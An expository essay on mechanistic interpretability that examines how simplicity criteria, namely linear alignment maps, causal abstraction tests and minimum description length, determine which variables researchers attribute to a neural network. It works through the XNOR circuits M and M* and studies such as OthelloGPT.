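# How simplicity criteria decide which ontology we attribute to a learned system

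## What it means to attribute an ontology to a learned system

A neural network is a computer program containing millions or billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers choose the program's general form and the training procedure, but nobody writes down the steps by which the finished network reaches an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, try to recover those steps. They report findings such as "this network represents whose turn it is" or "this part compares the two inputs". In making any such statement, they assume a set of things for the network to represent and compare. That set, together with the relations among its members, is an ontology.

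A trained network does not come with a list of its variables, and several lists may fit it equally well. Researchers mostly choose the list that is simplest by some standard, so the variables they attribute to a network depend partly on what they count as simple.

### Weights, activations and parts

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. After training, they stay the same for every input. An input enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule, often replacing negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are called activations, and they change with every input. Each position in a layer's list is called a neuron. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total, so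 the activations at any depth are a sum of contributions from the input and all the earlier layers (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a tiny network by hand that clearly shows how activations can be given a meaning. Two of its neurons receive the inputs x1 and x2. One computes x1 − x2, the other computes x2 − x1, and both replace a negative result with zero. Inputs of (1, 0) give activations of 1 and 0, inputs of (0, 1) give 0 and 1, and equal inputs give two zeros. The activations are equal exactly when the inputs are equal, so it is natural to say that the pair represents whether the inputs match. Neither neuron does this alone, since a zero in the first could mean either that the inputs match or that x2 is larger.

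Treating those two neurons as one part is an example of *decomposition*, the division of a system's activations, weights or computation into parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes decomposition as the first step of reverse engineering, after which researchers guess what each part does and test the guess. The network's built-in divisions turn out to be poor guides to where to divide it. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Whole layers seem too coarse, and some representations may spread over several of them. Researchers have therefore looked for parts that cut across the built-in divisions, so they can no longer rely on those divisions to decide when to stop. *Rival decompositions* are different decompositions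 that fit the same system equally well, by whatever test is in use.

An *ontology* is the set of variables, and the relations among them, that someone uses to describe what a system represents or computes. It differs from a decomposition, which divides the system into parts without specifying what they represent. Researchers usually arrive at both together, because someone who groups two neurons into one part normally already has a variable in mind, such as "the inputs match".

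The word *feature* causes confusion because people use it both for parts of a network and for properties of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four parts of a network it can refer to: individual neurons, directions in the space of activations, entries in a learned dictionary of such directions, and nodes in a circuit diagram. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal item that carries it, and its *content*, which is what the item stands for. Content matters most for questions of ontology, so a *feature* is best understood as a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent, usually as a direction in its activations.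 The activations of a layer with 512 neurons are a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, and the point's position along it gives the feature's strength.

### Two circuits, one behaviour

Geiger and colleagues give an example, small enough to check by hand, of how much two ontologies can differ while fitting the same behaviour. The example has two circuits, each taking four binary inputs, A1 to A4. Both are built only from XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs agree and 0 when they differ.

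Circuit M compares the inputs in pairs and then compares the results:

- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

Circuit M* has the same first comparison, but its other inner variable takes in all four inputs at once, and the output merely copies that variable:

- D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4)), computed in a single step
- C = D2

Three inputs show how the two compare.

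| A1 A2 A3 A4 | B1, B2 in M | C in M | D1, D2 in M* | C in M* | XNOR(D1, D2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs agree in every row and on the other thirteen possible inputs, because substituting the definitions of B1 and B2 into M's formula for C yields the definition of D2. The inner variables do not agree, since B2 and D2 have opposite values in the second and third rows.

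Even so, the state of either circuit determines the state of the other. B1 is the same as D1, and the last column of the table reproduces B2, so B2 = XNOR(D1, D2). In the other direction, D2 = XNOR(B1, B2). D1 has no influence on the output of M*, but it is needed to recover B1 and B2, because D2 alone indicates only whether the two comparisons had the same result.

Suppose a sealed device behaves like this, and its inner state can be read equally well as (B1, B2) or as (D1, D2). Which variables does the device have? We can't settle this by looking at the gates if the device is a trained network, because the researcher has to find the "gates" too.

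### What hangs on the choice

The circuits correspond to a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects, say two shapes and two faces, and judges whether both pairs show the same relation (same or different). Let A1 and A2 stand for the shapes and A3 and A4 for the expressions on the faces. Then B2 means "the two faces have the same expression", and D2 means "either both pairs match or neither does". No single variable of M* is about the faces alone.

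Suppose that on one trial the shapes match and the faces match, so the right answer is 1, but the subject answers 0 with the inner state D1 = 1 and D2 = 0. In the variables of M*, the subject judged the shapes correctly but made a mistake in the overall comparison. The same state translates into the variables of M as B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, which means the subject took two matching faces to be different. We would therefore attribute a false belief about faces to the subject if we used M, but no belief about faces if we used M*.

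Error matters here because philosophers commonly treat the possibility of error as part of representation. Geiger and colleagues count an internal item as representing a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the item could misrepresent the property. B2 meets all three conditions within M. In M*, no single wire carries the content, so they have to stretch the notion of an internal item to include operations on the circuit, such as replacing one of its functions with another.

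The choice between M and M* also affects predictions about how quickly a system will adapt and where it will fail on the way, so the two are not the same account in different words. If the faces are replaced with arrows that point up or down, Geiger and colleagues argue, a child who has internalised M needs only to register the arrows as values of A3 and A4, and the rest runs as before. M* would cope just as well if the arrows entered in the same way. But if the system has to learn the new comparison from scratch, M requires relearning B2, a rule with four cases, while M* requires relearning D2, which has sixteen.

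Geiger and colleagues accept that M* implements M in a minimal sense, but they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. They define this minimal sense through causal abstraction, in which interventions on a simple causal model match corresponding interventions on a detailed system.

Williams and colleagues are more willing to accept rival accounts, and question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules without supposing that only one of these levels contains the real mechanism. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should likewise judge a decomposition by how well it serves understanding, prediction and control. This view is persuasive when two accounts differ in their level of detail. It helps less with M and M*, which have the same inputs, output and number of inner variables, but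 differ over what one of those variables is about. A pluralist may keep both, but then has no single answer to what went wrong on the trial with the faces. Barez and colleagues still consider it an open problem whether the field should expect a unique mechanistic description or accept several.

### The same puzzle in a trained network

OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. The network received only lists of moves and learned to predict which moves were legal. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether the network's activations also encoded the state of the board, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from the activations. Non-linear probes recovered the colour on each square with high accuracy, but linear probes, which can only take weighted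 sums of the activations, did poorly. The natural interpretation was that the network represents black and white discs non-linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. A linear probe trained on these labels reached 99.6% accuracy in the best layer. With black and white labels, a non-linear probe reached 98.7%, but the best linear probe reached only 75.0%, not very far above the 61.8% achieved by always guessing the most likely state of each square.

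The two vocabularies are related as M and M* are. A disc is "mine" exactly when "the disc is black" and "Black is to move" are both true or both false, which is an XNOR. Given whose turn it is, either description can be derived from the other, so the probes show that "mine" and "yours" are easier to read off, but not that the network has one vocabulary and lacks the other. Nanda and colleagues did find some evidence for "mine" and "yours" that doesn't depend on ease of reading, since certain attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. They also found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, so neither vocabulary covers everything it does.

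The linear probes treat the board as 192 separate features, one for each combination of a square with "mine", "yours" or "empty". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) instead uses a probe that learns one vector for each of the 64 squares, one for each of the three states, and a map that binds squares to states. This factored probe reads the board with about 99% accuracy, as the linear probes do, and using either kind of probe to edit the network's activations changes its predicted moves in the expected way. The factored probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Whether the network represents squares and states or 192 separate features therefore depends on how much weight this difference in parameter count should carry.

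### Four things that can be simple

An account of a network involves its activations, its weights, its causal graph, and the translation from the system to human concepts. Any of these may be simple while the others are not, so "choose the simplest account" is ambiguous until we specify which of them should be simple.

An account describes the activations simply if it needs few active parts, or few bits, to record what happens on each input. Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that search for such accounts by learning to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Their features do not form a unique decomposition, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises the further worry that features of the activations may not be features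 of the model. For example, if smiles and red backgrounds always occurred together in the data, a single variable for both would describe the activations compactly, even if later layers used colour and expression for separate purposes.

Sharkey and colleagues stress that activations pass through a network's mechanisms but are not the mechanisms themselves. Even a tidy list of directions in activation space doesn't show how the network computes one direction from another. Weights are closer to the mechanisms, so some researchers decompose them directly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents one such method, which looks for small parts of the computation that have short descriptions and that we can understand one at a time and then put back together. The method makes fewer assumptions than competing methods about the form of a network's representations. It still assumes a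 preference for short descriptions, but applies it to weights instead of activations.

A causal graph shows which variables depend on which. It can be simple because it has few variables or few arrows, or because the rule at each variable is easy, but a graph that is simple in one of these ways may not be simple in another. M divides the computation among three two-input rules, whereas M* does nearly all of it in one four-input rule and then copies the result. Many graphs can also describe the same weights, because the researcher decides what counts as a variable before drawing any arrows.

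The translation maps the network's activations to the variables of the proposed account. In the OthelloGPT studies, the probe was the translation, and the case for "mine" and "yours" was largely that a linear probe was enough. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar result for the task with the two pairs. In a network trained on that task, no grouping of whole neurons matched circuit M, but rotating the activation space was enough to reveal it. The rotation replaces the neurons with new axes, each of which mixes many neurons.

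Simplicity of translation, unlike the other three, depends on who the translation is for. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts for which humans have no words. An account of such a network in familiar terms might need a long and awkward translation, while an account in the network's own terms might need only a short one that readers wouldn't understand. A researcher who considers only human concepts and picks the easiest to read off will get an answer even if the network uses none of them.

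## Why behaviour and interventions leave several ontologies standing

Circuits M and M* give the same output on every input, so watching a device from outside can't show which of them it contains. Intervening on the device, by changing an inner state and observing the output, rules out many accounts that fit the behaviour. How many it rules out depends on what counts as changing one inner state. Philosophers debated versions of that question decades before anyone asked it about a neural network.

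### Rabbits and rocks

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but people whose word meant "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life" would say it on the same occasions. The linguist can point and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the words translated as "is the same as" could mean "is part of the same animal as", and then the answers would fit "undetached rabbit part" equally well. Quine concluded that nothing about the speakers makes one translation correct and the rest wrong. In *Ontological Relativity* (1968), he added that linguists choose "rabbit" because they expect a short word to stand for a whole, lasting object, and he thought this expectation came from the linguists themselves.

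Hilary Putnam made a related argument about computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that any ordinary object, even a rock, implements every automaton that has no inputs or outputs. An automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. Suppose one alternates between states A and B. A rock's surroundings keep altering it slightly, so over four seconds it passes through four different physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. Putnam's conclusion for automata with inputs and outputs was slightly weaker. He argued that anything with the right outward behaviour implements every automaton that would produce that behaviour.

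David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock happened to do. An object implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions from other states. He found that even this condition was too weak, since any object containing a reliable clock and a dial could satisfy it for every inputless automaton. He therefore required that the automaton's state have several components, that each component correspond to a separate part of the object, and that the parts affect one another as the components do. By this standard, a device that implements M needs one part for B1 and another for B2, and both must act on the part for C.

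Geiger and colleagues take up Chalmers's demand by using causal abstraction to define what it means for a system's parts to match an algorithm's variables.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. M is a causal model, and so is a neural network, with neurons as its variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value while leaving every other rule unchanged.

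An interchange intervention uses a value that the variable really takes on some other input. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a "base" input and note the output.
2. Run it on a "source" input and record the value of the chosen variable.
3. Run the base input again with the variable held at the recorded value, and let everything that depends on it recompute.

An intervention on M can use 1110 as the base input and 1001 as the source. On the base input, B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and the output is 0. On the source input, B1 = 0. Setting B1 to 0 during the base run gives C = XNOR(0, 0) = 1, so the output changes. To intervene on a network in the same way, a researcher records the activations of some neurons on the source input and pastes them into the base run.

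Using natural values matters in practice. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%. Pasting in their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. The model depended on a constant signal from them, and there was no sign that they carried information specific to Paris, though someone who had only tried zeroing could easily have concluded that they did.

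To claim that a network implements M, a researcher has to say which parts of the network correspond to which variables. In the simplest case, each variable of M gets its own group of neurons, no neuron belongs to two groups, and a rule converts each group's activations into the variable's value. Causal abstraction then requires two routes to agree. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the variables of M, or translate the intervention first and run M. In symbols,

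τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the simple model, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the model, and τ translates states of L into states of H. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation alone does not locate H's variables anywhere in L. The separate groups of neurons do that.

The hand-built network of Geiger and colleagues passes this test, with one pair of neurons for B1 and another for B2. Trained networks rarely divide so neatly, so researchers begin with an alignment map, an invertible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap coordinates instead of neurons, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish its run. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output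 matches the algorithm's prediction. Distributed alignment search trains the alignment map to maximise this agreement.

We may prefer an account that scores less than perfectly, as Geiger and colleagues show with a network that follows M except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. A variant of M with this exception built into the rule for B2 fits the network perfectly, but under that variant the network's response to the pair is correct. We can call the response an error only if we prefer M, which fits less well. One reason to prefer M is that it is simpler, so simplicity can matter even when interventions distinguish two accounts.

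### What each circuit permits

Interventions seem to distinguish M from M* immediately. Flipping B1 always flips the output of M, but nothing in M* depends on D1, so flipping D1 never changes the output of M*.

The sealed device whose inner state can be read in either vocabulary has only four states. After it has received 1110, someone could move it from its present state to each of the others.

| Change | B1, B2 | D1, D2 | Output |
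|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Flip B1 alone | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Flip D1 alone | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Flip B2 alone, or D2 alone | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

In every row, the two accounts agree on which state the device ends up in and what it outputs from there. They disagree only about which changes affect a single variable. Flipping only B1 in M corresponds to changing both D1 and D2 in M*, and flipping only D1 in M* corresponds to changing both B1 and B2 in M. Each account correctly predicts the effects of its own single-variable interventions and, after translation, those of the other's.

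The translation can also handle an intervention that stays in force while the inputs vary. Holding B1 at 0 in M corresponds to replacing two rules in M*, so that D1 becomes the constant 0 and D2 becomes XOR(A3, A4), which is 1 when A3 and A4 differ. Geiger and colleagues count compound operations like this as interventions, provided that they combine as ordinary ones do, so that we can perform one without disrupting another and the order doesn't matter. Anyone who wants to exclude them needs a further reason to treat B1 as one thing and the pair of changes in M* as two. If the device had a wire for B1, that would be a good reason. In a trained network, neurons are the nearest thing to wires, but the variables that interest researchers are usually spread over many neurons.

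### Counting the explanations of small networks

A great many accounts can pass the tests in common use, even without elaborate translations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many by training networks on logic gates such as XOR. The networks were small enough for the researchers to enumerate the candidate accounts.

The study covers two approaches. Some researchers first look for a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret what its neurons do. Others start from an algorithm and search for a place in the network that responds to interchange interventions as the algorithm predicts. Researchers using either approach have two questions to answer, what is being computed and where, so across the two approaches there are four answers that might not be unique. None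 of the four was unique in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

| Question | Test | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Is there one circuit? | Run each subnetwork by itself | 85 circuits made no errors |
| Does a circuit have one interpretation? | Match logic gates to the neurons' activations | 535.8 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Does one algorithm fit? | Try interchange interventions for two algorithms | Both had perfect accuracy |
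| Does an algorithm have one location? | Try the possible groups of neurons | 159 locations for the two algorithms together |

That makes more than 45,000 accounts of a network that computes a function with four possible inputs. In a larger set of experiments, Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such location, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The search in these experiments skipped the densest circuits, so the circuit counts are underestimates.

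Some of this variety is trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that anyone can turn a faithful circuit into another by adding a variable that does nothing, or by expressing an inner variable in a different basis. Many of the 45,000 accounts may differ in similarly unimportant ways. Differences between two algorithms that both succeed are harder to dismiss. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the inner variables represent different things in each case.

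Méloux and colleagues found that keeping only the sparsest circuit did not leave a single explanation, and they doubted that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) helps to explain why simplicity does not settle the choice here by separating two sources of the problem. Sometimes the evidence is too thin to decide between the explanations researchers are willing to consider, and then it helps to consider fewer, for instance by requiring simplicity. At other times the network contains several pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour, and more targeted interventions are the better remedy. The paper gives an example with two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally.

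Later work has looked at when circuits come closer to being unique. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also trained small networks on logical tasks and found that methods for making them sparse were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Wider layers produced more equivalent circuits. Simplifying the task left networks with a single causal pathway but more redundant circuits. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues found that networks had fewer valid explanations when they had to learn several gates at once, although the decline levelled off after four gates. A network with little spare capacity for its task allows fewer alternative explanations.

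### Many circuits in language models

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but there are reasons to expect many. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of subsets of connections grows so fast with a network's size that different subsets must add up to nearly the same final signal. If the model's top answer scores far enough above the alternatives, the small difference between those signals does not change the prediction.

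Yavuz found overlapping roles of this kind in a small group of neurons. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to the villain Scar. Pasting in the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure, appearing in 13 of 15 low-confidence cases and 4 of 13 high-confidence ones, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

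But different circuits need not involve different ontologies. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must predict D. The researchers drew the tokens (words or pieces of words) from four frequency bands, from rare to common, with a mixed sample as a control. They ran three circuit searches per condition in each of five Pythia models (a family of openly available language models), which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different. But connections found in only one band also helped in the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands did not hurt performance either. Repeated searches within one band also returned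 different circuits, which suggests that the search method picks from a set of interchangeable ones.

A test that finds no difference might be insensitive. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked for this by training small transformers to use two different rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer, and their method distinguished them. Their result may still not hold elsewhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Rival circuits are therefore weak evidence of rival ontologies until someone swaps their parts and compares the effects.

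### Any algorithm, any network

All these results concern neurons, connections or fairly simple groupings of them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the alignment map can be any reversible function whatever. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, at least under interchange interventions. The theorem has five assumptions:

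- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, there are some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

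A language model can easily meet these conditions. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly represent different inputs differently, if we ignore rounding. A model could in theory have words it can never output, but earlier studies suggest this is rare.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer and builds the alignment map in two pieces. One piece handles activations as they arrive at a layer, before any are swapped there. The possible patterns of these activations can be listed, whereas a single coordinate can take more values than any list could hold, so the map can give each pattern its own value on every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole pattern. For example, if the coordinate assigned to B1 is 0.7313, a lookup table can recover everything the algorithm needs from the run so far, including the correct value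 of B1.

The other piece deals with the mixtures that swaps create, in which B1's coordinate comes from the source and the rest come from the base. A mixture that arises only through a swap has no activations assigned to it yet, so we can choose which activations it converts back into. The mixture determines what the algorithm would output after the swap, and we choose activations from which the remaining layers produce that output. Each output has uncountably many suitable activations, so some always remain unused and the map stays reversible.

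This construction depends very little on how the network itself does the task. The lookup table contains the algorithm's computation, and the conversion back into activations produces the answer. Putnam likewise defined A by listing cases, as "r1 or r3", and his conclusion about automata with inputs and outputs closely resembles the theorem. Chalmers's demand for separate parts does not rule out the construction, because each variable has its own coordinate. However, the coordinates are separate only after the translation, and each may depend on all the neurons in the layer.

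Sutter and colleagues also trained three kinds of alignment map to see how far this happens in practice: maps that leave the neurons as they are, rotations, and reversible neural networks of various sizes. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations gave lower accuracy in the third layer of a small network than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the early layers hold the variables of M. With reversible networks, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer distinguished the early layers from the third. These maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

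The experiments with language models used sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Using reversible networks as alignment maps, the experiments aligned this algorithm with randomly initialised Pythia models at 100% interchange accuracy, even though those models cannot do the task and the theorem therefore does not apply to them. Interchange accuracy depends only on outputs after a swap, and the alignment map determines the activations after a swap, so a powerful map can supply an ability that the network lacks.

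An algorithm that first copies one of the four objects and then does everything else in a single step stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the reversible networks were too small. In the mango task, maps trained on one set of names failed on new names, so generalisation could be a test of an attributed algorithm. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

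A further experiment followed a 410-million-parameter Pythia model through training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map aligned the algorithm with the model almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began. One-layer and two-layer maps did so only as training went on. With rotations, alignment improved roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Training therefore reduced the complexity of the map needed to align the algorithm.

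Geiger and colleagues think their account survives the theorem. An unrestricted alignment still gives complete control over the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, and they see the proof as a recipe for finding the right interventions. This is a fair defence if control is all we want. But the recipe works equally well for M and M*, so it gives no reason to attribute one rather than the other.

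### Linear maps as a simplicity criterion

Most published studies avoid the theorem by allowing only linear alignment maps, usually rotations. This restriction is a preference for simple translations. A rotation of a layer with 16 neurons takes 120 numbers to specify, while the lookup table in the proof needs an entry for every possible input. The restriction excludes any account that lacks a short translation of this particular form, however well the account fits.

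The restriction can decide between M and M*. Suppose the sealed device stores B1 as a horizontal position and B2 as a vertical one, so its four states are the corners of a square. Flipping B1 always moves the state horizontally. Flipping D1 alone moves it along one diagonal from two of the corners and along the other diagonal from the remaining two. No fixed direction stands for D1, so a linear map, whose coordinates are fixed directions, can recover M but not M*. If the device stored D1 and D2 on the axes instead, the same test would favour M*. The answer now depends on how the device is built, as we wanted, but also on our decision that straight directions are what matter.

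There is a good argument for allowing only linear maps. A typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily read whatever a linear map can read from the previous layer. Geiger and colleagues call linear readability a decent heuristic for what later parts of a system can use, and they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The Pythia experiment also supports the restriction, since only the results for rotations, which are linear, followed the model's progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues found this evidence appealing but could not turn it into a formal justification.

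The main objection to searching only for linear directions is that this assumes an answer to the question under study. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear search will miss it, and the researcher may conclude that the variable is absent. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, that learned to repeat strings of symbols. In these networks, the direction of a vector encodes which symbol appeared, and its length encodes the symbol's position. A linear search would give a poor description of this mechanism, even though it is not especially complicated.

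*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) argues that linear maps can also be too permissive. Its example is a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, with an added neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. But a linear map can define a new coordinate halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. When a researcher swaps that coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman, the difference in gender pushes the activations along the verb direction, and "is" becomes "are". The model then appears to have a variable that makes the verb plural when the subject is a woman. Real models also have directions that separate inputs without affecting the output in question. The study found spurious variables of this type in tests of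 grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

The class of linear maps thus excludes some variables that networks use and admits some that they don't. Moving the boundary would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled place to put it. Researchers who used probes had faced the same problem, because a sufficiently powerful probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activations. One of their proposals was to use minimum description length to penalise each bit of complexity instead of setting a sharp boundary.

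## Minimum description length and the choice of language

Under the minimum description length (MDL) rule, the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down, including the bits for whatever it leaves unexplained. An alignment map with one more adjustable number than its rival is slightly worse, and a lookup table with an entry for every possible input is far worse, so we don't need a separate rule to exclude it. But we can only count bits after choosing a language to write in, and circuits M and M* are so small that this choice decides which is simpler.

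### Shortest programs and two-part codes

Any regularity in data lets us describe the data more briefly. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third is irregular except that 0s are four times as common as 1s, which is enough to compress it to about 7,200 bits. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. No algorithm can find that program for every sequence, so practical versions of MDL use more limited languages.

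The simplest practical version is a two-part code. It selects the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D once the hypothesis is known. Suppose we want to fit a curve to some points. A straight line is quick to describe but may leave large errors to record. A curve that passes through every point leaves no errors, but it can need as many coefficients as there are points. The smallest total usually lies somewhere between the two.

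If a hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, the second part has a standard formula, L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H). Data with a probability of 1/8 take three bits, for example. L(H) has no such formula. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis may have a long description in one code and a short one in another, so the method could become arbitrary.

### The invariance theorem

The usual reassurance is a theorem that Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

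|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

for every sequence x, where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A. The proof uses interpreters, programs that run programs written in another language. If we put a LISP interpreter written in Python in front of the shortest LISP program for x, we get a Python program for x. The Python complexity therefore exceeds the LISP complexity by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x.

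The constant eventually stops mattering when rival hypotheses make different predictions and the data keep coming. If one hypothesis needs an extra tenth of a bit to encode each observation, it needs 10,000 extra bits after 100,000 observations, and the excess eventually exceeds any constant. More data can't distinguish M from M* in this way, because both predict every output correctly. L(D|H) is zero for both however long we watch the device, so the comparison depends entirely on L(H).

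Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) report in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* that Kolmogorov thought reasonable languages would disagree about complexity by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. He considered this good enough to define the complexity of *War and Peace*. But a disagreement of hundreds of bits is too large for comparing two circuits that we can describe in a couple of dozen bits. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which proposes a computable measure of complexity for short sequences, calls the dependence on language "a fundamental problem" at that scale.

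The theorem also allows languages built to favour one answer. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to construct one from any general-purpose language. For any sequence that needs a long program, the language can be changed so that one very short program runs the long one. The new language can still express every computation, and the theorem still holds for it.

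### Scoring the two circuits

A truth table lists a rule's output for every combination of its inputs. A rule with two inputs needs 4 bits, a rule with four inputs needs 16, and a rule that copies one input needs 2. We can add up these bits for each circuit.

Another language could have parity gates as its basic parts. A parity gate outputs 1 when an even number of its inputs are 1. XNOR is the two-input case, and the rule for D2 is the four-input case, with A1 to A4 as inputs. Suppose a parity gate with any number of inputs adds one unit to the description length and a copy adds nothing.

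| Language | Cost of M | Cost of M* |
|---|---|---|
| Truth tables | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 bits | 4 + 16 + 2 = 22 bits |
| Parity gates | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 units | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 units |

M is simpler in truth tables, but M* is simpler in parity gates. D1 does nothing in M*, but leaving it out shortens M* only to 18 bits in truth tables or 1 unit in parity gates, so both results stand. Counting the wires, which both scores ignore, makes more difference. If each wire also counts as one unit in the parity language, M has six wires and M* has seven, so they tie at nine units.

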